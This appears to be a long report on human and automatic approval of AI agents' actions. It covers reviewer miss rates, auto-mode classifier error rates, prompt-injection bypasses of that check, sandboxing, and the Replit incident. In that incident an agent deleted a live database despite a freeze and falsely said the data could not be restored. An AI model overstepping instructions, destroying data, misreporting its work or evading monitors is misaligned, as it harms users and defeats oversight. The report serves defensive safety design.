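Results in the game also varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any one reviewer. Players approved every command in 7 per cent of cases and caught every threat in 35 per cent, sometimes by blocking nearly everything.

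The automatic check's miss rate also varies. In a different set of commands, which the safety company Apollo Research designed to defeat the check, it missed 12 per cent, then 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warns against treating 7 per cent as the miss rate for real work.

To make its own calculation, an organisation first needs the number of dangerous proposals a year. It can't simply count the ones its reviewers refuse, because that leaves out the ones they miss. If it knows their miss rate, it can correct for this:

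dangerous proposals = dangerous proposals refused ÷ (1 − miss rate)

Suppose reviewers refused three dangerous proposals last year and had a miss rate of 0.85 in tests. This implies that the agents made about 20 dangerous proposals and the reviewers approved about 17 of them. A manager who didn't know the miss rate could easily take the three refusals as a sign that the agents rarely do anything dangerous.

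The miss rate itself has to come from test requests whose correct answer the organisation knows. Bridges recommends random tests of people and tasks, grouped so that each group contains similar responses, and gives a standard formula for how many to run:

number of tests = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ c²

Here p is the expected share of correct responses and c is the acceptable margin of error, at 95 per cent confidence. Measuring reviewers' accuracy to within 5 percentage points takes 138 tests if they are right about 90 per cent of the time, and 384 if they are right half the time. Bridges advises at least 30 tests in any case. In one chemical plant's operating area, testing every operator once a year on all 130 alarm responses would take about 22 hours each, or 1 per cent of their working time.

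An organisation with two layers should give both the same test requests and count how many get past both, which the tester study makes possible. Measuring each layer separately and multiplying the results would hide any tendency for both to miss the same requests. The organisation should also measure the layers as they normally operate and use the resulting figures without adjusting them. A miss rate measured after training already includes the benefit of that training, so reducing it further for training would count the same benefit twice, as Chambers and Pearson point out for plant data.

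Reviewers may still do better in tests than in daily work. Bridges and colleagues suggest doubling the error rate seen in drills to allow for the stress of a real emergency. Approvers are more likely to be bored than stressed, but a similar allowance seems wise, since the radiologists in the mammography study missed two and a half times as many cancers in daily work as in a test session. To be 95 per cent confident of a miss rate below 10 per cent, an organisation needs 29 tests in a row without a miss (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05). If it also doubles the error rate, the miss rate in tests must be below 5 per cent, which requires 59 tests in a row without a miss.

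## Designing approval steps that people can carry out

An organisation can often improve a weak approval step by changing what it asks the reviewer to do. Most of these changes take time, and some that look like extra protection may let through a greater number of dangerous actions.

### Which actions to send for approval

An approval request prevents harm only if the action is harmful and the reviewer recognises that it is. The value of asking is therefore:

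value of a request = chance that the action is harmful × share of such actions the reviewer catches × cost of the harm

Suppose that one in 500 of an agent's requests to delete a shared folder is harmful and would cost $10,000 if approved. The administrator knows which departments use which folders, so she catches half of the harmful requests. Asking her to approve each deletion therefore prevents an average of $10 in damage per request (0.002 × 0.5 × $10,000). The agent also runs long scripts, and one in 100 of them would do as much damage. She can barely read the scripts and catches only 2 per cent of the harmful ones, so asking her prevents an average of only $2 per script. The scripts need a different safeguard, because they are five times as likely to be harmful and her approval stops few of the harmful ones.

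Official advice tends to focus on the danger and say less about whether a reviewer could recognise it. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, for example, names four triggers for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. Irreversible actions are a sensible place to start because nobody can correct them afterwards, and they may be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8 per cent of about a million actions by agents built on its models were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would ask for approval about eight times. But an AI model made these estimates, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering. An agent whose job is deleting files would probably have to ask much more often.

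Reviewers can also disagree about what counts as risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had an AI model judge 125 actions in the roles of three different reviewers. The cautious reviewer labelled 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one labelled 87 safe. Real people might agree more closely, but "ask before anything risky" still leaves more to interpretation than a list of folders, accounts and amounts. A program can also apply such a list without relying on the agent's judgement.

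### Fixed checkpoints and pauses that the agent starts

Safin and Balta distinguish two ways to trigger an approval request. A checkpoint pauses the work at a fixed step, no matter how good the agent's output looks. In an escalation, the agent itself decides to pause, for example because its confidence is low or its instructions conflict.

A checkpoint works even when the agent is confidently wrong. If the agent believes a folder is abandoned, it still has to ask before deleting it, but it also has to ask about every folder that really is abandoned. Escalation saves the reviewer's attention for cases the agent is unsure about, but she never hears about a mistake the agent doesn't suspect. Even when the agent does ask, she may approve a mistake.

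Anthropic reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped, it offered the user a choice between approaches 35 per cent of the time, and sought approval or confirmation before an action only 11 per cent of the time. Most of these pauses seem to be about what the user wants, so they are weak evidence of how well the agent recognises danger. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. To find out, someone would have to examine the harmful actions it took without asking.

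Safin and Balta describe a public-sector organisation whose agent emails incoming documents to the responsible department. At first, an expert confirmed every item before the agent sent it. As the agent's sorting became more accurate, the organisation switched from this checkpoint to escalation, sending only low-confidence items to an expert. That seems reasonable where a misdirected document does little harm, though Safin and Balta don't give the error rate that justified the change. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one item in 1,000 is misdirected, an organisation would have to check about 3,000 items without finding an error (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Past approvals aren't enough, because the expert may have approved some errors.

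One workflow can use both methods, with checkpoints at the few steps where a mistake would be serious and permanent, and escalation elsewhere.

### Single actions, plans and finished batches

Per-action approval lets a reviewer stop a specific command, but she sees each command in isolation. Forty requests to delete one folder each may all look harmless, while a list of the 40 folders would show that the agent is emptying the finance department's archive.

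A plan gives her that overview before the agent acts, and Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of plans. But she may then assume that the agent will follow the plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers made this assumption. That risk is another reason to have a program enforce the plan.

In batch review, the agent completes a unit of work, then shows all the changes together, so the reviewer judges its actions rather than its plan. This protects against harm only if the changes haven't yet taken effect. On the file server, the agent could move 4,300 files to a holding folder and let the administrator check the list before the server erases anything. She won't read 4,300 names, so the list should start with the files most likely to matter, such as those opened recently.

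### What the reviewer sees

A good approval prompt gives the reviewer facts that could lead her to refuse. "Delete 4,300 files from the archive?" gives her almost none. It would be more useful if it also showed who owns the files, when anyone last opened them, and whether a backup exists. The server should supply these facts directly, because agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own work, as Mitchell and colleagues point out.

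Showing the administrator the agent's reasons for the deletion may not help. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only in some conditions, especially when following the explanation takes less effort than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to check. People also mistake fluent writing for accuracy, so a well-written justification could make the administrator more likely to approve a bad deletion.

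"Pre-commitment" may also help: a reviewer records her own view before she sees the AI's recommendation, so that the recommendation can't influence it. The administrator could list the folders that must stay before she sees the agent's proposal, and the program could then flag any that the agent has selected. Spatola's own research gives some support for this. People who received direct answers from an AI system came to rely on it more, and were then worse at noticing even obvious errors. Pre-commitment takes time, so it suits a few important decisions a day. It may also be unpopular, since Mitchell and colleagues report early evidence that users dislike designs that reduce over-reliance.

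Some platforms now let reviewers change an action as well as approve or reject it. LangChain, a software framework for building agents, lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject an action, and Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand an action back to a person who changes its details. If the administrator objects to one folder in a list of 30, she can remove it from the list. If she could only approve or reject the whole list, she might approve all 30 to avoid starting again.

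### Who reviews

The person who gave the agent its task often knows the most about it but also wants it finished. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody approve work they benefit from, and that reviewers have the expertise to judge it. A separate reviewer also comes closer to the independence engineers require before they give a person's response the 0.1 credit. But a reviewer from another group may lack the knowledge that makes review worthwhile, and is unlikely to know, for example, that the finance department still uses its exports from 2019.

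The owner of a folder is often the best person to approve deletions from it. The head of finance, for example, didn't write the administrator's instructions, gains nothing from a quick clean-up, and knows what the finance files are for. The disadvantage is delay, since the head of finance has other work.

The evidence for separating roles is mostly indirect. Mitchell and colleagues did not test it, and neither they nor the process engineers report how much it lowers an approver's miss rate. The evidence is stronger for making reviewers accountable for their decisions, which reduced over-reliance on older decision aids. Judging reviewers by how fast they clear the queue gives them an incentive to rely too much on the system.

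### How many requests a day

Each additional request gives the reviewer another chance to catch something, but it may also tire her. Turan simulated a reviewer whose reliability r, the chance that she catches a dangerous action, depends on the number n of requests she has received:

r(n) = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (n − C), for n above C

The reviewer catches every dangerous action (r = 1) until the number of requests exceeds her capacity, C. With a capacity of 25, her catch rate falls by two percentage points with each request after the 25th. It reaches 60 per cent at the 45th request and stays at 20 per cent from the 65th onwards.

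Turan applied this formula to the 125 actions, of which 83 were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. Fixed rules and an AI model together gave each action a risk score. Actions that scored above a cut-off went to the reviewer, and the rest went ahead without review. Turan varied the cut-off to see how many dangerous actions got through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
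|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending every request for approval is worse than sending a middle share. At capacity 25, for example, a reviewer who receives all 125 requests catches every dangerous action among the first 25, does steadily worse over the next 40, and misses 80 per cent of those among the last 60. She would miss about 52 per cent overall if the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the queue. The simulation's figure is slightly higher, at 57 per cent, presumably because more of the dangerous actions came late.

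This result comes from a simulation and follows from its assumption that reviewers tire in this way, as Turan acknowledges. The formula has not yet been fitted to real people. The simulated actions were also unlike ordinary work, since two-thirds were dangerous. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, whereas the testers in Anthropic's study missed most dangerous commands from the start. For reviewers like them, cutting the number of requests might recover at most the 12 percentage points they lost over a long session.

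The model helps explain how an extra request could do harm. Sending an action for review never makes that action more likely to get through, because even an exhausted reviewer catches 20 per cent of harmful actions, and nobody catches an action that skips review. But each request tires the reviewer, which makes her more likely to miss a harmful action later. Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind many harmless ones. When 88 per cent of routine actions need the reviewer's approval, the attack succeeds 40 per cent of the time with 50 harmless actions. When only 26 per cent need it, the attack fails until there are about 100 harmless actions, but succeeds roughly 80 per cent of the time with about 250.

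This model doesn't establish a safe daily limit, because Turan assumed the capacities of 10, 25 and 50. An organisation could look for its own limit by planting harmful requests at different points in the day and finding when reviewers start to catch fewer of them. Some products already interrupt users rarely. Cursor, which makes a programming agent, reports that about 7 per cent of chats in its automatically reviewed mode interrupt the user.

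### When nobody answers

Waiting indefinitely for approval is usually safest when an action is irreversible, but a user whose job stalls all night over one question has a reason to turn the questions off. While the agent waits, it can continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, and the program can send the request to a second reviewer after an hour. If nobody replies by the deadline, the request should count as refused.

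An agent can reasonably act without an answer to its approval request when waiting is more dangerous than acting and somebody can undo the action. For example, it could lock an account that a thief appears to be using.

Waiting creates two further problems. First, the situation may change before the answer arrives. If the agent proposes a deletion at night and the administrator approves it in the morning, somebody may have saved new work in the folder in between. The program should tie her approval to the exact command and the state of the files, and ask again if either has changed. Second, a half-finished job can be worse than one that never started, for example if the agent has moved only part of a database. The program should therefore ask before the first step that the agent can't safely leave incomplete.

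OpenAI required users to watch Operator, its agent for using websites, while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and had it decline some high-risk tasks altogether.

### Planted errors, breaks and rotation

In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues collect several measures for keeping reviewers alert. They did not test any of these measures, so the case for each depends on other research.

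Planted harmful requests or errors can measure how much a reviewer misses. If she approves one, Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving her a break, a different task or retraining.

Planted harmful requests might also keep reviewers alert by making danger less rare, but this would take a lot of them. If the administrator gets 200 requests a day, planting two more makes only about 1 per cent of the total harmful. Reaching 10 per cent would take 22 a day, and 10 per cent was still the "rare" condition in the experiment on mind wandering. Reviewers might also learn to recognise the planted requests and catch those while missing real ones.

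Breaks and rotation are easier to justify, because they address causes that researchers have measured. Process engineers expect far more errors once boring, demanding work has lasted 45 minutes, so a break before then should help, although nobody seems to have tested this with people who approve an agent's actions. But a break can only restore a reviewer to how well she performs when rested, which for Anthropic's testers was poorly. With rotation, each new reviewer has to learn what the agent is doing and may not know the files as well as her predecessor did.

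Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. Evidence from Allegheny County is encouraging, since child-welfare workers there had learned to judge cases before their tool existed and often overrode its wrong scores. But this doesn't prove that occasional practice would maintain the skill.

Breaks, rotation and planted errors don't depend on a reviewer noticing that she is tired. A program can close the approval screen after 40 minutes whether or not she feels she needs a rest. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance. If managers use the results to rank staff, reviewers may start refusing harmless requests to protect their scores.

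### Reasons to keep people who catch little

An organisation may have good reasons to keep a human approver even if she stops few dangerous actions. She may know about things no automatic check could detect, such as a promise somebody made to the finance department in a meeting. Stopping even a few dangerous actions can be valuable if nothing else would have caught them.

Accountability is another reason. When an agency refuses someone a benefit, the applicant can reasonably expect an official to answer for the decision. Safin and Balta cite research by Diebel and colleagues (2025) in which people saw decisions as less fair and trusted the responsible official less when AI decided alone than when a person stayed involved.

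Spatola argues that human approval can become "procedural theater", in which an official is formally responsible but in practice relies on the machine. The official then takes the blame for errors that the working conditions made hard to catch, and the public gets a false assurance. Spatola proposes testing whether officials can still detect the system's failures after long exposure to it, and making sure they can override it in practice. An official who has 40 seconds per case and needs a manager's permission to disagree can't fairly be held responsible for the outcome.

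The third reason is the law. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include some used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. An agent that tidies a company's file server would not normally count as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risk, the autonomy level and the context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state.

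The article also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. That is a weak protection by itself, since experiments found that neither training nor instructions prevented the bias. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds a more practical requirement that organisations using a high-risk system assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

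Neither article requires a person to approve every action. The closest rule concerns systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before an organisation acts on it, except in some police, border and asylum work.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed their original start date of 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate.

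It is not yet clear how regulators will judge whether human oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods that range from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist could confirm that there is a reviewer with a stop button, but only a test of her decisions would show how often she uses it when she should.

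### Signs that an approval step has stopped working

An approval step can fail without any visible change, because requests and approvals keep coming. Mitchell and colleagues suggest several warning signs, most of which can also have an innocent cause.

| Sign | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same | The requests have become simpler or more familiar |
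| Complex requests take no longer than simple ones | The prompt summarises the complex ones well |
| The reviewer disagrees with the agent less and less | The agent has improved |
| She no longer opens files or asks questions, even when the stakes rise | The prompt now shows her what she used to look up |
| The agent's summaries become more confident and easier to skim as reviewers tire | A software update changed the agent's style |
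| She approves planted errors | The planted requests were unclear or not really harmful |

The last sign is the strongest, because the organisation knows the right answer in advance. When one of the other signs appears, a manager can have somebody else judge a sample of recent approvals without seeing what the reviewer decided. If the second person would have refused several, the organisation should stop relying on the approval step until it finds the cause.

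## Replacing routine approvals with an automatic check

If an organisation's reviewers approve most of the dangerous requests they receive, it can hand routine approvals to a program that checks each action before it runs. This replaces a procedural safeguard with an active one, because a program, rather than a person, now has to detect the danger.

The automatic check also gives the agent more autonomy. An administrator who used to answer every deletion request now hears from the agent only occasionally, so her role shifts from approver towards observer. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under its previous default. Safety can rise along with autonomy if the automatic check misses fewer dangerous actions than the administrator did.

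OpenAI has made a similar change to its programming agent, Codex, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. In their illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay within a fixed boundary and need no approval. A separate agent reviews the other 720, each of which would have interrupted the user, and approves 713. Codex finds a safer way to continue in four of the seven refused cases, so the user hears about only three.

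### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode allows some actions outright, including reading and searching files and making most edits inside the project's folder, which programmers can review through the version history. Users can also write rules that allow or forbid particular actions. Most other actions, including commands that change something and requests to outside services, go to the check, an AI model that works separately from the agent.

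The check has up to two stages. The first is fast, gives only a yes or a no, and is biased towards blocking. If it passes the action, the action runs. If it blocks the action, the model reasons through the case in a slower second stage before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the second is seldom needed.

When the check blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation. Some failures of the check are also safe. For example, if Anthropic's server should review an action but returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action.

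### How often the check is wrong

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the check, which it had run on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First look alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both looks | 0.4% | 17% |

The second look more than doubles the miss rate, but the check would be hard to use without it. The first look alone blocks 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, so a session would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions, and the user would have to answer prompts again. The second look lowers that rate to 0.4 per cent, so reaching the limit takes about 5,000 harmless actions.

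The second look is worthwhile only if dangerous actions are rare enough. If a harmful action costs $10,000 and a needless refusal costs $10, as before, the second look adds $1,040 to the expected loss from each dangerous action (0.104 × $10,000) and saves 81 cents on each harmless one (0.081 × $10). It therefore reduces the total expected loss only if there are at least about 1,300 harmless actions for every dangerous one. For an agent that does riskier work than that, the first look alone might be better.

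The low rate of false alarms also means that a larger share of the requests that still reach a person involve dangerous actions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, about one in six blocked actions will be, so a user reviewing them is no longer looking for something she almost never sees. She could still get into the habit of dismissing them, since, according to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean the check lacks information about the user's systems.

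The 17 per cent figure is uncertain because it is based on 52 cases, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 8 to 30 per cent. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude any overstepping that nobody noticed.

The miss rate can be much higher when users give vague instructions. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests that deliberately left the target, extent or risk of the work unclear. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81 per cent of those that overstepped. The check doesn't examine some kinds of action, and these made up more than a third of the 253. Among the actions it did examine, it missed 70.3 per cent of those that overstepped and blocked 31.9 per cent of the harmless ones. Ji and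 colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's because the workloads were very different. An organisation whose staff give agents short, loose instructions should still expect a miss rate above 17 per cent.

An automatic check can also err because the text of a command doesn't always show what the command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a check that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project. It then judges a short report of what happened, such as which files changed, and discards the changes if it blocks the command. On 682 programming tasks, an agent caused harm in 14.8 per cent with auto mode's own check and in 10.0 per cent with this one. The same agent caused harm in 19.7 per cent with no approval, but it ran in a different program, so that comparison is rougher. Wu and colleagues used other companies' models for both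 the agent and the check, so these results are better evidence about auto mode's design than about how well it works with Anthropic's models.

### Mistaking an instruction for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to some code), and the agent tried to force-push, which can overwrite the code's shared history. The user had said nothing about overwriting history. Similarly, if an administrator tells her agent to clear out the old exports, the check could identify that the agent is about to permanently delete the finance department's files and still treat her instruction as permission.

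The check infers the user's consent from the user's messages and the agent's actions. It does not read the agent's explanations or the results that its tools return. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent's arguments can't lead the check to a bad decision, and the check performed worse in tests that included both the explanations and the results. A version that read only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Reading the user's messages makes the check tolerable to work with, but it most often fails by misreading them.

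As of March, Anthropic had found no change to the check's instructions that solved this without making the check worse overall. The current documentation requires a user to name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. The user's consent normally covers one action. The check can still misapply this requirement because it is an AI model interpreting a conversation.

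If an administrator tells Claude Code "don't delete anything in the finance folder", the automatic check treats that as a reason to block such deletions, but the message can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a guarantee to write a rule instead, because Claude Code applies rules before the check runs.

### What the flagged sessions can show

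Anthropic has also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 corresponded to something like deleting rows from a production database.

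Serious harm (severity 7 or above) that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of auto-mode sessions. The rate was also lower in auto mode at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These people were doing their own work, which makes the comparison more realistic than the experiment with paid testers. But the percentages describe only flagged sessions, and the risk in an ordinary session also depends on how often sessions are flagged. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, there would be 63 seriously harmful manual sessions and 72 in auto mode, so auto mode would be slightly worse despite its lower percentage. If the systems flagged both kinds equally often, auto mode would be much better. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates needed to settle this.

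The two groups of users probably differed as well. Auto mode was not yet the default, so its users had chosen it, and Anthropic had told them not to rely on it for high-stakes infrastructure. Those who took that advice would have done their most dangerous work, where a mistake could more easily reach a 7, under manual approval. This would make manual approval look worse than it is. Session length could have the opposite effect, since an agent that works for hours without interruption has more chances to do harm.

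The model that graded the sessions may have shared the check's typical error, which is to infer consent that the user never gave. Any harmful action it wrongly classified as requested was left out of the count. Such errors would make auto mode in particular look safer than it is, because the harmful actions that get past its check often look requested.

The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the size of the difference, but it is consistent with the testers' experiment, in which the check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. Together they make it likely that auto mode is safer than manual approval as most people practise it. Neither study compared auto mode with careful review.

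### The hazard that remains

An automatic check that misses some actions leaves the hazard in place, so the worst case can still happen. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* acknowledges this and describes auto mode as one layer of protection inside a sandbox (an enforced limit on what the agent can reach), not a replacement for the sandbox. Manual approval has the same limitation, so this is no reason to go back to approval prompts.

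The check's misses matter more if it changes how people use their agents. At the rates in the testers' experiment, people miss 86 per cent of dangerous commands and the check misses 11 per cent, so agents could propose nearly eight times as many before the harm matched that under manual approval. An organisation that replaced prompts with the check and then ran ten times as many agents would suffer more harm than before. It may also give its agents more access. Anthropic says its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have rejected out of hand a year earlier. The check makes an accident with that access less likely but does not reduce the damage if one happens.

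When auto mode appeared, Simon Willison, the software developer who pointed out the remaining 11 per cent, wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) that he was unconvinced AI can protect against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for the agent in a file or web page. He trusts fixed limits on files and network connections much more, because an AI model's answers are not fully predictable. In August he asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and said he preferred agents without access to harmful data and tools. Later that month an outside researcher reported getting past the check, and in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) Willison agreed with the researcher that only a sandbox is safe for an agent that might attract an attacker.

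His argument is stronger for attacks than for accidents. An agent's mistakes don't adapt to the check, so a check that stops 83 per cent of them prevents most of the harm. An attacker can keep trying until something works. In one set of tests that Anthropic cites, attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on a single attempt, but 5 to 6 per cent of the time when attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt.

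Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, produced the results that Willison wanted confirmed. It tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. That is a good result, but testers learn less from repeating a scenario than from trying a new one. If 4 per cent of all such scenarios could succeed, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that a sample of 72 contained none of them (0.96⁷² ≈ 0.05).

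### Errors that the check shares with the agent

The check may also make the same mistakes as the agent it monitors. By default it runs on Claude Sonnet 5, another of Anthropic's models, and if that is unavailable it can fall back to the model running the session. Two similar models may misread an instruction in the same way, and the check would then approve the agent's error.

Having a separate agent do the check helps somewhat. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent under pressure to finish its task may treat an approval boundary as another obstacle, whereas a reviewing agent only has to decide whether the action should go ahead. But if nothing in the conversation shows that the finance department still uses its 2019 exports, neither model will have that information.

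The size of this problem depends on which cases were used to measure the miss rate. An agent that proposes an unacceptable action has already failed to recognise it as unacceptable, so a rate measured on real proposals includes the errors that the agent and the check share, while a rate measured on commands invented by researchers may not. Anthropic's 17 per cent is therefore a better guide to everyday mistakes than the 11 per cent from the testers' experiment, or the 9.7 per cent of synthetic overstepping cases that OpenAI's reviewing agent missed. However, Anthropic's figure is old, because the check ran on an earlier model in March, and the overlap in errors can change whenever the agent or the check does.

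### Where a person should still review

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Some customers in Vorwerck's account do so. An engineer at the software company Gusto switches out of auto mode and verifies each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure. Another, at the self-driving company Nuro, checks the agent's reviews of his colleagues' code before they go out.

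Such a reviewer may well catch more than Anthropic's testers did, but in Claude Code her review replaces the automatic check. Manual mode turns the check off, and a rule that forces a prompt for certain commands takes effect before the check would judge them. For those actions, the change improves safety only if she misses a smaller share of the dangerous ones than the check would have, which was about 11 to 17 per cent on Anthropic's figures.

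Planted requests can show whether she meets that standard. If she misses 30 per cent of them, she is a poor replacement for the check but could still be useful alongside it if she catches some of what it lets through. It would then make sense to run the check first and send her only the high-stakes actions that pass.

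## Removing the hazard by restricting what the agent can reach

To limit how bad an accident could be, a designer has to restrict what the agent can reach by changing its tools, data or permissions. Approval steps and automatic checks don't limit the severity of an accident. Delegating less to the agent removes a hazard only if the agent also loses the access it needed to do the harm.

### What each restriction does to the hazard

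Some restrictions eliminate a hazard, some shrink it, and some only contain it. In the table, "credential" means a password or a token, a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password.

| Restriction | Effect on the hazard | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding a tool or credential | Eliminates harm that requires it | The agent finds another way to do the same thing |
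| Read-only access | Eliminates changes and deletions | The agent leaks or misreports what it reads |
| Separate test and production systems | Eliminates direct damage to live data | A bad change passes the tests and somebody releases it |
| Caps on amount or rate | Shrink the largest loss | Many small losses add up |
| Write staging | Contains a bad change until somebody commits it | Somebody commits it unread |
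| Sandbox | Contains what the agent does inside it | The sandbox has a gap |

Withholding a tool or credential is an inherent safeguard if the agent has no other way to cause the same harm. Safin and Balta point out that one deployment of a model can have read-only access to a database while another can write to it, with no change to the model. An organisation can therefore remove this kind of hazard without waiting for a better model.

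An agent often needs only part of what a tool can do. Safin and Balta's "tool fencing" limits which targets a tool can address or which values it accepts. For example, a tool for moving files might accept only paths inside the archive folder. The tool itself rejects any other request, so the limit doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

A designer can also limit how long access lasts. Hendershot describes a European company that stored many tons of phosgene, a toxic gas, between two stages of manufacture, then switched to a process that makes phosgene on demand without storing it. A credential that expires an hour after the server issues it follows the same idea, because after that hour the agent has no working credential to misuse.

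A cap is an inherent safeguard when the largest loss it allows is too small to do serious harm. Hendershot's household example is a recommended maximum of 125°F for hot water, to prevent burns. An organisation should set a cap for all its agents together as well as for each one. If 40 agents can each spend $500 a day and the same bad instruction misleads them all, they can lose $20,000 a day.

With write staging, the agent creates a draft or pending record, and a separate commit makes it official. Safin and Balta treat this as reducing the agent's reach, because anybody can discard the draft without changing the official record. But if a reviewer commits every draft unread, every bad change enters the official record, so under the approve-everything test the protection is procedural. Staging still makes review easier, since the reviewer sees the finished change and has time to examine it.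 If the record system doesn't support drafts, the organisation can add a staging layer, though this adds some delay.

A sandbox is a passive safeguard. The agent can still run a destructive command, but the command affects only what is inside.

### The agent that deleted a live database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the app's live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" to prevent changes. The agent told him that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself.

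When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked after its database queries came back empty. That explanation is weak evidence, since the agent was also wrong about the rollback. There is better evidence for the design fault. According to SaaStr, the app used a single database for both testing and live data, and the agent had direct access to it. Lemkin's team had not realised this.

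Lemkin was already relying on an instruction not to touch the data, which he had given the agent eleven times in capital letters. Repeating an instruction adds little protection, because whatever leads an agent to ignore it once can do so again. According to SaaStr, Replit's design also made it impossible to enforce a freeze.

An approval prompt would have given Lemkin a chance to stop the deletion. He had good reason to refuse any change during a freeze, so he might have done better than the testers in Anthropic's study, who approved about 86 per cent of dangerous commands. But he didn't know that the test and live data shared a database, so a request to clear test data could have looked harmless. He had also spent more than 100 hours working with the agent, long enough to get used to its prompts.

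If the agent had held credentials only for a separate test database, the same command would have emptied that database and left the live one intact. Lemkin would have lost only test records, even if nobody had noticed the command in time.

Suppose an agent tries to wipe its database twice a year despite its instructions, and that losing the live data costs $50,000 while losing the test data costs $200.

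| Protection | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| Instruction only | $100,000 |
| Approval prompt, reviewer misses 86% | $86,000 |
| Approval prompt, reviewer misses 10% | $10,000 |
| No production credentials, no reviewer | $400 |

To do as well as the last arrangement, a reviewer would have to miss no more than one dangerous command in 250.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of the two databases "to prevent this categorically", The Stack reports. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live production database and reads it through a read-only copy.

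The agent can still affect live data indirectly. If it changes the structure of the test database, for instance by deleting a table, publishing the app applies that change to the production database. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try them on a copy, and waits for approval. A user who approves everything could still lose a table of live records. Separating the databases stopped the agent from deleting live data directly, but preventing deletion through publishing still depends on the user's approval. This is a large improvement, because users publish less often than the agent runs ordinary commands, and the warning is specific.

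### When a permission allows more than it seems to

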